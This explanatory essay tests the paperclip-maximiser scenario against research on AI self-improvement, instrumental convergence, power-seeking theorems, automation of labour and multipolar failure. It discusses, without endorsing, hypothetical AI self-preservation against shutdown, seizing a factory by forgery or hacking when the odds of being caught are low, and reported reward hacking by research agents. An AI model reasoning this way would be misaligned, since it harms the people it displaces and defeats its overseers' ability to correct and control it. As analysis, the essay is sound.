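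The system also had clear limits. It did not change its underlying model or the rules for choosing agents from the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best commercial systems.

Trials also give weaker protection than proofs. A new version can pass a programming test despite having become worse in some way the test doesn't measure, and later versions built from it inherit the fault. *RSI-Env* (2026) shows this happening with ordinary skills. An agent that set out to improve its knowledge rose from 82% to 88% on a test of short factual questions but got worse at difficult science questions. Another agent, which could see its benchmark scores as it worked, did better than the others on command-line tasks but fell to 65.6% on the factual questions.

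The Darwin Gödel Machine also has an advantage that the plant AI would lack. It is tested on programming and also modifies itself by programming, so an agent that gets better at one usually gets better at the other. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this would not hold for an agent tested on writing poetry, because writing better poems needn't make it better at changing its code. Likewise, if the plant AI kept whichever version made the most paperclips, it would be selecting for skill at running factories, which needn't make it better at changing its code.

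Hyperagents are an attempt to remove this limit. Each one combines the part that does the task with the part that makes improvements, and it can rewrite both. Some developed a lasting memory and ways of tracking their own performance. After practising on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, hyperagents were better at producing agents that grade mathematics. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. In principle, a factory AI could learn to improve itself in the same way. But in these experiments the models stayed fixed and people chose the tests, and according to the paper, the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

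### Whether the improved system is a better improver

The plant AI's revisions would come faster and faster only if each version were better than the last at making the next one. Few experiments test this directly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget. Without that comparison, a system could reach a high final score by searching for a long time, without getting any better at improving itself.

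Chen and colleagues also describe a robotics study in which the system kept accepting changes that passed its tests, although the robot never learned its task. A factory AI that improved its software in this way could make many upgrades that passed its tests without producing any more clips.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an AI's improvements to a research agent with those made by human engineers. The researchers work for Weco AI, which sells a research agent. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the agent's software but leaves the language models unchanged. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade on a set of AI research tasks from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had reached 0.749 after two years of work. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks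 that were not used to select the rewrites, including one in weather forecasting. It also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, where reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%.

Srikanth and colleagues then put an improved agent in charge of making further improvements and compared it with the human-designed agent. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the researchers consider three runs too few to be conclusive, and more would have cost too much. It therefore remains unclear whether the better research agent that AIDE² produced is also better at improving agents.

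The gains may also be less impressive than they look. *Dalek* cites Wang and colleagues, who found that, with the same budget, automatically rewriting the software around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computing time per problem.

Designing a successor also requires new ways of training, and current agents are weak at developing them. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents ten research projects and asked them to improve the algorithm each project uses to train its model. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0, the agents averaged 0.166 and the best system reached 0.250. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns. Agents were much more likely to attempt this with more reasoning effort, but even at the highest setting they closed only about a tenth of the gap to the best possible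 result.

These experiments make the story's early rounds of self-improvement fairly believable. A plant AI with access to its own code and a good set of tests could probably make itself more useful. The experiments give much less support to the later rounds, in which the AI outperforms every engineer, trader and lawyer, because the systems that changed the most about themselves still used a model that somebody else had trained.

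### One agent or many services

The story also assumes that one AI does all of these jobs. The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that advanced AI could be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service would plan the factory's shifts, another would order steel, and others would develop new services as companies needed them. Together they could do any job a general agent could, but none would need a lasting goal of making clips.

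Drexler did not expect this to stop AI from improving quickly. On his account, automated research could speed up AI development across many tools and laboratories without any single agent rewriting itself. These improvements could compound without the AI that runs the factory taking part.

The best-known argument on the other side, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, predates his report. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published it in 2016 in response to earlier proposals for AI that only gives advice. Branwen argued that agents will outcompete such tools, partly because people are slow. A factory whose AI suggests a new machine speed and waits for the shift manager's approval will lose business to one whose AI adjusts the speed itself. Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run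 and which calculations are worth the time.

AIDE² gives this second point some support. Its first version kept refining whichever solution had scored highest. The final version divided its attempts among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution, so it had improved, among other things, how it chose what to try next.

Branwen's argument is convincing about systems that act without waiting for approval, but we can infer less from it about how large their goals will be. An AI can adjust machine speeds every second without permission and still have a task that ends with the shift. Competition could push owners to assign broader tasks. Steel orders depend on the production schedule, which depends on sales, so a single agent that handles all three may do better than three that don't coordinate.

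Developers have so far built something in between. They sell general models, which looks less like Drexler's separate services, but they usually give each job a limited scope, as he expected. AIDE² had a fixed budget for every task, and AlphaEvolve works on one program with one evaluator. A factory could give a general model a series of such jobs, or put it in charge of the whole plant with a single instruction to make as many clips as possible.

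### A factory that rents its AI

A factory would more plausibly get a very capable AI by renting a general model that the developer improves. The developer has the weights, compute, researchers and tests, and decides when to release a new version, so the factory only has to accept the update.

The factory's AI would improve in jumps, as new versions replaced old ones. The owners might have given an earlier version a large budget and access to the company's accounts because they knew what it could and couldn't do. The next version would have the same budget and access, plus new abilities that nobody at the factory had asked for or tested.

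A plant AI's changes to its own tools and instructions could make the jumps from model updates larger. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the model inside their original coding agent with a newer one, its score on SWE-bench hardly changed, going from 20.0% to 19.0%. The same replacement raised the self-modified agent's score from 50.0% to 59.5%. After a year of such changes, a plant AI might gain much more from an update than its developer's tests on the bare model would suggest.

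The factory would still help finance new chips by renting the model, and Cunningham and colleagues add that the economic growth AI brings also generates more training data. One paperclip factory would contribute almost nothing to this, but thousands of businesses renting the same model could finance much of its improvement.

Renting also changes where the goal comes from. The developer trains the model for all its customers, and the factory adds the instruction to maximise clips afterwards, as text. A new version would receive the same text, but its training would not have given it any special drive to make clips. Renting makes the fourth step much easier to believe, but it makes the second step, that the system keeps its target as it grows more capable, harder to believe. Suppose the person who gave the fourth step 10% now gives it 80%, but lowers the second from 80% to 20% because a rented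 model is unlikely to treat a customer's instruction as its final goal. With the other five steps still at 80%, the probability of the whole story rises only from about 3% to about 5%.

A harmful goal or habit would more likely come from the developer's training, as reward hacking does. It would then be present in every business that rented the model, whether or not the business made paperclips.

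## Why resources and survival would serve almost any goal

The plant AI needs steel, electricity and money to make clips, and it can't make any while it is switched off. The fifth of the seven claims is that this gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, even though nobody told it to. Much the same reasoning would apply if it were making staples or malaria vaccines. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

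### The chess robot and the plant AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote the best-known early version of the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates these drives with a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It would play better with more computing power, so it also has a reason to break into other people's computers.

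Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012 and avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, and an AI could seek to survive for similarly unemotional reasons. Each of the main instrumental goals Bostrom lists would help an AI make more paperclips.

- Survival: the plant AI can go on making clips only while something like it is running.
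- An unchanged goal: its future versions will work on clips only if they still count clips.
- Greater ability: better forecasts and machine designs get more clips out of the same wire.
- Resources: it can turn steel, energy and computing power into clips, or into equipment for making them.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton expects an AI much smarter than people to take control from them much of the time, because that is how to get things done. Hinton accepts that a really smart AI told to reduce carbon dioxide would realise that nobody wanted it to get rid of people. But he doubts that this makes people safe, because present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given.

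Omohundro also claimed that powerful AIs would come to behave as if they were maximising something. Suppose the plant AI preferred mill A's steel to mill B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, and would pay a small fee for each swap. A trader could take it through all three swaps repeatedly, collecting the fees and leaving it each time with the steel it started with. An AI that could inspect its own code would have a reason to remove this inconsistency. But as Bostrom points out, an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a trader loses little by staying inconsistent. Most of the arguments below concern strict maximisers, and an AI with loose or conflicting aims might never have much reason to become one.

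Bostrom attached other conditions. Greater ability is worth less to an agent that can get reliable expert advice, or for which the effort of learning outweighs the benefit. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent that can't easily collect or use more resources may do better with what it has, and one with equally powerful competitors may find that they have already taken everything.

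His strongest claim is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it had built one self-copying space probe, it could gather material across much of the universe with almost no further effort. It would have a reason to do so even if it cared about only one planet, since it could use the material to defend that planet. Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop it either. If it valued a paperclip made next century at a thousandth of one made today, it would discount the resources needed to launch a probe next century by the same factor.

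A few goals would not be served by more resources, however easy those were to obtain. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. More resources would clearly help an AI that aims to maximise a clip count.

### A town the AI doesn't care about

Some people argue that a very capable AI would leave humans alone because space contains far more energy and metal than Earth. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show what this argument must assume.

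The model divides the universe into regions. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the total. Its actions can use up resources, produce them, or both, and some actions require certain resources.

The main theorem concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. Suppose the agent can collect resources there without using up more than it gains, and that these resources would allow a plan that scores higher elsewhere than any plan without them. Then every optimal plan collects some resources from the region, because the agent could improve on any plan that left it untouched. The theorem still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

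In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the factory and the town each have four bits, every factory bit is 0, and the AI scores a point for each 1 in the factory. If it uses only the factory's bits, it must burn two to change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the town's four bits, it can change all four factory bits and score 4.

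Suppose the town's bits are all 1s and the AI values each at a quarter of a point. It still burns all four and scores 4, because leaving them alone would score only 3, with two points from the factory and one from the town. If the town's bits were 0s and the AI valued each 1 there at two points, it would burn factory bits to change the town's, which would help the residents only if they happened to want 1s.

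The larger supply of energy in space doesn't by itself protect the town, since the AI could collect that energy and take the town's resources too. Anyone who expects the AI to leave the town alone must argue that it would lose more than it gained by taking those resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same test to trade, where the agent cooperates with people only as long as that brings in more than taking their resources by force.

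The theorem is weaker than the toy example, however, because it requires only that the AI collect something. An AI that put one solar panel on an empty roof in the town would satisfy it. The model assumes an agent that can find the best plan in a world it understands completely, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the results may have little bearing on which plans a more limited system would find. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes survival awkward to represent. It would represent people fighting back only as part of a region's response to the agent's actions, and it doesn't show how much the agent would lose as a result.

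### Three end states against one

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with an agent whose goal is fixed, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what can be predicted about an agent whose goal is unknown.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other keeps it running and lets it choose one of three permanent end states, such as managing a factory, a farm or a library. Only the value of the final state matters, because the agent will be there forever. If the values of the four end states, including shutdown, are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice three times in four. With 99 end states within reach instead of three, it would be the right choice 99 times in 100.

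The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown receives the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues use the word "most" in this sense. They prove that if one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This requires some technical conditions, chiefly that the two sets don't overlap with the other possible outcomes.

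The paper also applies the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one fixed state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of valuing those states therefore favour survival, though most of these valuations are nothing like the game's real scoring.

One definition of power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each end state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down gets 0.5 on average, while one that can choose the best of three end states gets 0.75. By this measure, an agent that stays switched on to keep those choices open is seeking power.

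The theorem about end states covers agents that behave optimally and care about their average reward over an unlimited future, in a world with a finite number of states. The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the paper's main example, an agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to favour either direction if rewards are random, because it ignores what its first step makes possible.

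The theorem doesn't cover what training produces. Training doesn't pick goals by shuffling values among states, and it may not produce an agent that maximises its reward. Turner himself has warned against reading too much into the result. He and his colleagues note that even superhuman systems rarely behave optimally, and that designers try to choose good rewards, so the possible assignments of values aren't equally likely in practice. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

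The theorem adds little for the plant AI in the story, because we already know its goal is to make clips, and it can't make any after a shutdown. The theorem would be more useful for a rented model whose goals nobody can identify, but only if training resembled a fair shuffle. A developer who successfully rewarded the model for stopping when told to would be deliberately choosing from the quarter of cases in which shutdown is best.

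### How much the tendencies prove

Gallow studied randomly selected desires and found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving desires, and making choices that leave more options open later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even goal preservation, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

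A bias of this kind can be weak. Suppose an agent has three choices. Two each lead to a certain outcome, and the third is a coin flip between two other outcomes. If every outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, the coin flip is the best choice about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each certain outcome. Averaging two values makes a very high result less likely, so the coin flip is best slightly less often than the one time in three expected by chance. The bias is real, but too small to mean that almost every agent would avoid the coin flip.

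It's also unclear which way such a bias would push the plant AI. Taking over a neighbour's factory is risky, so a preference for certainty counts against it. But human managers and regulators are unpredictable, so the same preference might lead the AI to reduce their influence.

Bostrom argues that some things would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them. Another philosopher, Sharadin, argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this inference needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An action might promote a goal by making success more likely (the probabilistic account) or by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes (the fit account). Sharadin argues that neither account can support the dangerous form of convergence.

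Resources are useful for almost any goal, but that doesn't establish that an agent will pursue them in a particular situation. In the factory, a bigger warehouse makes a large order more likely to succeed than doing nothing would, but less likely than spending the same money on wire. If the plant AI pursued everything that was more useful than doing nothing, it would waste its budget. This objection is weaker for a strict maximiser, which compares whole plans and picks the one with the most expected clips, but which plan that would be is still an open question.

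Thorstad, who doubts an intelligence explosion because of diminishing returns, also argues that power-seeking theorems don't support predictions of catastrophe. There is a gap between the two, because the theorems use a broad sense of power-seeking. In the small case above, an agent seeks power by staying on, much as a worker does by saving money. A catastrophe requires an agent that takes so much power that people permanently lose control.

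Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction. This is more reassuring for a general model that has picked up many concerns from human text than for the plant AI, which places no value on anyone's welfare. Even a modest concern for people might not be enough, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result still holds for an agent that cares about a region but values what it could gain from it more.

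### Buying or seizing a second factory

Suppose the plant AI expects to make 900 million clips over the next ten years, and a neighbouring company owns a factory that could make 50 million a year. Buying the factory would use money that could otherwise buy wire for 200 million clips. Over ten years the factory would make 500 million, so the purchase would add 300 million and bring the total to 1.2 billion. The AI would therefore buy it, as would a human manager with the same target.

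Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects a rational system to divide its resources so that a little more would help equally in any use. The plant AI would therefore stop buying factories for a while once another dollar spent on wire or computing produced more clips than another dollar spent on factories.

Omohundro also expects an AI with no other constraints to consider taking what it needs by manipulation, theft or violence. The plant AI could forge ownership papers or take over the neighbour's computers, which would save the purchase price and bring the total to 1.4 billion clips. But if someone caught it and the owners scrapped it at once, it would make none. Seizing the factory therefore beats buying it only if the chance of success is above about 86%, since 86% of 1.4 billion is about 1.2 billion. The table shows how this threshold changes with the circumstances.

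| Circumstances | Best lawful plan | Chance of success needed to make seizure better |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years; the owners scrap an AI that is caught | Buy: 1,200 million clips | 86% |
| Ten years; a court returns the factory and imposes a fine worth 100 million clips | Buy: 1,200 million clips | 67% |
| Ten years; seizure ends other deals worth 300 million clips | Buy: 1,200 million clips | Seizure is never better |
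| Three years; the owners scrap an AI that is caught | Keep one factory: 270 million clips | 64% |
| An order for 300 million clips within ten years | Buy a reserve factory: 99.9% chance of filling the order | Seizure is never better |

Law affects the comparison through the chance that the AI is caught and the penalty it then faces. A fine would deter the plant AI much less than scrapping, because after a fine it keeps its first factory and can go on making clips. Omohundro thought people would need both AIs with cooperative goals and a legal system able to restrain other AIs, as existing laws restrain human criminals.

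The third row shows that losing trade can deter seizure even when the AI is certain to succeed. If steel suppliers stop dealing with an AI that steals, a successful seizure leaves it with 1.1 billion clips, less than it could get by buying. The deterrent works only while the plant AI needs those suppliers and can't seize their mills too.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use similar reasoning to argue that AIs should have some legal rights. They contend that under present law, humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. For example, suppose each side gets 6 from peace and 2 from open conflict. If only one side attacks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 2.

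*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs can make a long series of small deals that benefit both. If those deals added 3 to the value of peace in the example, peace would be worth 9, and neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, which would be worth 2, than to stay peaceful, which would be worth 0. Trade would make peace stable only if each side had good reason to believe that the other would keep the peace.

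A deadline can remove the reason to buy the second factory without removing the reason to steal it. With only three years left, the factory would make 150 million clips and cost the equivalent of 200 million, so the plant AI wouldn't buy it. A successful seizure would still raise the total from 270 million to 420 million, because there is no price to earn back, and the threshold would fall to 64%. If preparations took two of the three years, the stolen factory would add only 50 million clips and the threshold would rise to about 84%. If they took all three, the plant AI would have nothing to gain.

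A limited target gives the plant AI even less reason to seize resources. Suppose it only has to fill one order for 300 million clips within ten years, and its own factory gives it a 99% chance of doing so. Adding a neighbour's factory as a reserve would raise this to 99.9%. Buying that factory could still make sense, because the plant AI has no other use for the money once it has enough wire. Seizing it would give the same 99.9% at best, and less if there were any risk of being caught. If the neighbour refused to sell, and being caught meant failing the order, the plant AI would need more than a 99.1% chance of getting away with the theft for it to be worth trying.

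These thresholds depend on what the plant AI can do, and its abilities may change while its goal stays the same. Software that only schedules machines would have almost no chance of seizing and keeping a factory. A system that could outwit the neighbour, the police and its own owners might have a 99% chance. In the first case in the table, it would then expect 1.386 billion clips from seizure, more than the 1.2 billion from buying. Bostrom warned that an agent which cooperates because cooperation serves its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Years of lawful purchases would therefore be weak evidence of how the plant AI would behave once it expected to get away with theft.

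## When human workers become a cost to remove

The plant AI can value its 200 workers the same way it values the neighbour's factory, by comparing the clips they add with the clips it could make from what they cost. In the story, this comparison leads from redundancy notices to the end of humanity in a few sentences, combining three events that need not follow one another.

Dismissing the workers is the easiest. It requires machines that do their jobs for less and owners who agree to the change. The dismissed workers can still look for other jobs, own houses and vote. The sixth of the seven claims, that human labour becomes unnecessary everywhere, requires machines that can do every job clip production depends on, from mining iron ore to mending power lines.

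An AI might harm people because they use land and energy that could go into making paperclips, or because they might interfere. Either way, it would need enough power to do so without being stopped. It could remove one safety guard or threaten one inspector long before machines could do every job, but it would have to wait to kill everyone until it no longer needed human maintenance crews.

### The price of a worker

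Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, puts an American manual worker's pay at about $40,000 a year and the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000. Suppose such a robot could do a worker's job at the wire-bending machine, lasted five years and needed $10,000 a year for power and repairs. It would cost $30,000 a year, so the plant AI would replace the worker. If the robot wore out after two years, it would cost $60,000 a year and the plant AI would keep the worker, unless the robot also ran through the night and did the work of three people.

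Most jobs include some tasks that the robot can't do. Suppose people still have to do 5% of the factory's work, such as freeing a tangled coil of wire, and nobody can speed that part up. The factory could then run at most 20 times faster with its 200 workers, however fast its machines were. The AI laboratory had the same kind of limit because it still needed people for a tenth of its work.

Whether those workers keep their jobs depends on demand. A company that could sell no more clips than before would keep ten of them and dismiss 190. The plant AI counts every clip whether or not anybody buys it, so as long as it could get enough steel, it would move all 200 to the remaining tasks and try to hire more. Each worker would support 20 times as many clips. An absence that used to reduce output by 1,000 clips would reduce it by 20,000, so wages might rise.

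The rise in wages might not last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a possible path for wages, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Wages grow while machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. In the factory, the limit of 20 and most of the workers' bargaining power would disappear as soon as a robot could untangle wire.

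Economists call tasks like these weak links or bottlenecks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by Jones and Tonetti that automation can produce explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and it is an open question whether any weak links would survive it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour would remain necessary, even with unlimited compute, if some essential physical task could not be automated. If compute is limited, human labour would remain necessary even if the task could be automated, as long as doing so took enough compute. But the paper assumes that such essential physical tasks exist, and a robot that could do them all would remove this need for human labour.

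### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people would keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 clips or inspect 100 crates a day, while a worker can make 20 clips or inspect 10 crates. The worker is worse at both jobs, but if she inspects 10 crates, she frees a tenth of the machine's day, enough to make 100 clips. The plant AI therefore gains more by having her inspect crates than by having her make clips or leaving her idle.

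Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this reasoning to radiologists. An AI might be better than a radiologist at difficult judgements, but it could read thousands of routine scans with the compute it used on one such judgement. The hospital does better if the radiologist makes the difficult judgements and the AI reads the routine scans.

The argument depends on the worker being there anyway. But she eats, heats her home and takes up land. If the plant AI could use those resources to make 500 clips a day, and she adds only 100, a pure clip-maximiser would make 400 more clips a day without her. Comparative advantage determines which job she should do if she stays, but it gives the plant AI no reason to keep her. Training her to inspect 20 crates would raise her contribution to 200 clips, still less than the 500 the AI could make with her resources.

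The same gap can exist in an ordinary labour market. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they too have a comparative advantage in something.

Econlib describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If that compute costs $10 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person $15, and if the cost falls to $1, the wage falls too. Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, while labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. However, total wages can rise while many people's wages fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy would eventually limit production,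 since investment can't create more of them, and that wages would quite plausibly fall below what a person needs to live.

### What the law changes

Today the plant AI can't give up the worker's 100 clips a day to gain 500, because the law keeps most of the 500 out of its reach. Dismissing her would save her wage and the cost of heating her part of the building, but it wouldn't give the AI her house, her food or the land under her street. If the wage and heating are worth 60 clips a day, employing her yields a net gain of 40, so the plant AI keeps her. To get the other 440, it would have to buy what she owns at a price she accepted, or break the laws against theft and killing.

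Employment law does much less to keep her in the job. In the United States, a company of this size must usually give 60 days' notice before it closes a plant or dismisses most of its workers, which only delays the change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes add to the cost of human labour, while AI systems face few equivalent rules. Laws that protect workers can therefore give employers more reason to replace them. A tax on robots would give employers less reason to do so, but a large enough productivity gain would outweigh the tax.

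Property law also protects people only to the extent that they own something. If the market wage fell to the value of 100 clips a day while food and housing cost the value of 500, a person without savings or public support could starve without anyone breaking the law. She would need a share in the machines or support funded by taxes on their output. A rich automated economy could afford both, but they depend on people keeping enough political power to demand them.

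### Robots that build robots

People are still necessary as long as machines need human help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that human labour has always complemented machines, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. Robots that could do nearly all skilled work, including building more robots, would end that shortage.

Forethought divides the resulting "industrial explosion" into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. The 200 people in the factory would wear cameras and microphones, and the plant AI would tell each of them what to do next. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Making each worker more productive would contribute roughly a factor of two, running firms better a factor of three, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones another factor of two.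 The last factor means that AI creates demand for manual workers in this phase, whereas the plant AI in the story dismisses them.

In the second phase, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. Many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, so together they could reproduce the whole set without any single robot having to copy itself. The third phase uses nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things faster because small objects take less time to make.

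To estimate how fast the second phase could start, Forethought compares American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their factories and equipment. These assets are worth about twice the annual output, so they would take about two years to produce their own value. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The comparison assumes that a bakery could make machine tools worth as much as the bread it makes now, so it probably overestimates the speed.

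A second estimate starts from how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night at twice an average worker's pace would do $240,000 of work a year and pay back its $100,000 cost in about five months. But new factories would also be needed, and building them quickly is expensive, which brings the estimate back to around a year. Forethought gives an initial doubling time of about a year in its main text, but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

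It matters a good deal whether the number of robots first doubles in one year or three. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots after 18 doublings, in just under six years, and the next doubling would take less than a week. If the first doubling took three years, reaching the same point would take nearly 18 years.

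Forethought thinks that doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals are a loose guide, since machines would also have to build things like chip factories to reproduce. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and warns that one slow-growing kind of equipment could hold back all the rest. The estimates mainly show that machines might become very numerous within decades or less once they could reproduce without people, but they aren't evidence that machines will be able to do this soon.

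### How many people the machines still need

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

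One of Lee's reasons is that human hands are hard to match, because they have a huge number of touch sensors and very fine control. A robot can learn to dance more easily than it can learn to pick up a soft object without crushing it. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Lee concedes that clumsy robots could still do a lot if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs for them to use.

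Maintenance may be a harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. It might perform perfectly in a demonstration and still be worthless to the plant AI. Lee also says that Starship's delivery robots already worked well and looked ready to spread everywhere when he visited the company six years earlier. The company has since grown, but its robots are still far from common.

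Supply chains add thousands of small jobs in awkward places. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams. Suppose 5,000 mines, ports and power stations each need one hour of human work a day. If all of that work were in one place, 625 people could do it in eight-hour days. Because it is spread across 5,000 sites, it takes at least 5,000 people, each idle most of the time. Lee thinks the true number would be in the tens of millions if AI directed everything and people supplied only the physical labour.

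Some of the necessary knowledge also isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which setting stops which machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on those skills, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

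Evidence from factories so far fits Lee's account better. Cotra says companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots that aren't very useful yet. Even in factories with almost no staff, she says, somebody still picks things up and puts them down. For most tasks, according to Lee, a simple machine bolted to the floor does 90% of the job more cheaply than a humanoid could, and a person carries the box of parts to it. A clip factory with no workers would still depend on people elsewhere for its steel, spare parts and electricity.

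Nobody seems to know how many people AI currently depends on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like someone to map every step from mines to data centres and track how the number falls. She is mainly interested in what happens before it reaches zero. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough who were willing, and it would no longer need the rest of humanity. The danger described in the sixth claim could therefore arise some time before the claim was strictly true. Cotra also mentions that a superintelligent system might design small self-copying machines based on biology, which would avoid most of Lee's objections. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

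### The production web

So far the story has involved only the plant AI. But people could also lose influence if many companies each automate to compete with the others, even if no AI rewrites itself, hides its plans or seizes power. This scenario does not depend on the third and fourth claims about self-improvement.

The computer scientist Andrew Critch described such a future in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software to help managers, who find that it can do almost their whole job. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another until they form a self-sufficient "production web". The web supplies people with cheap goods for years, but eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and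 machines don't.

Critch tells the story three times. In one version software replaces managers before engineers, in another the engineers go first, and in a third banks and regulators try harder to keep up. All three end the same way because competition drives them. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so stopping any one person doesn't change where the group eats. Likewise, switching off one plant AI would leave its market to a competitor with a similar system.

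In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) give the 2010 "flash crash" as a small real example of harm without a culprit. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell argue that companies in the production web would have reason to leave people out because they could then act faster internally and close deals faster with other automated firms.

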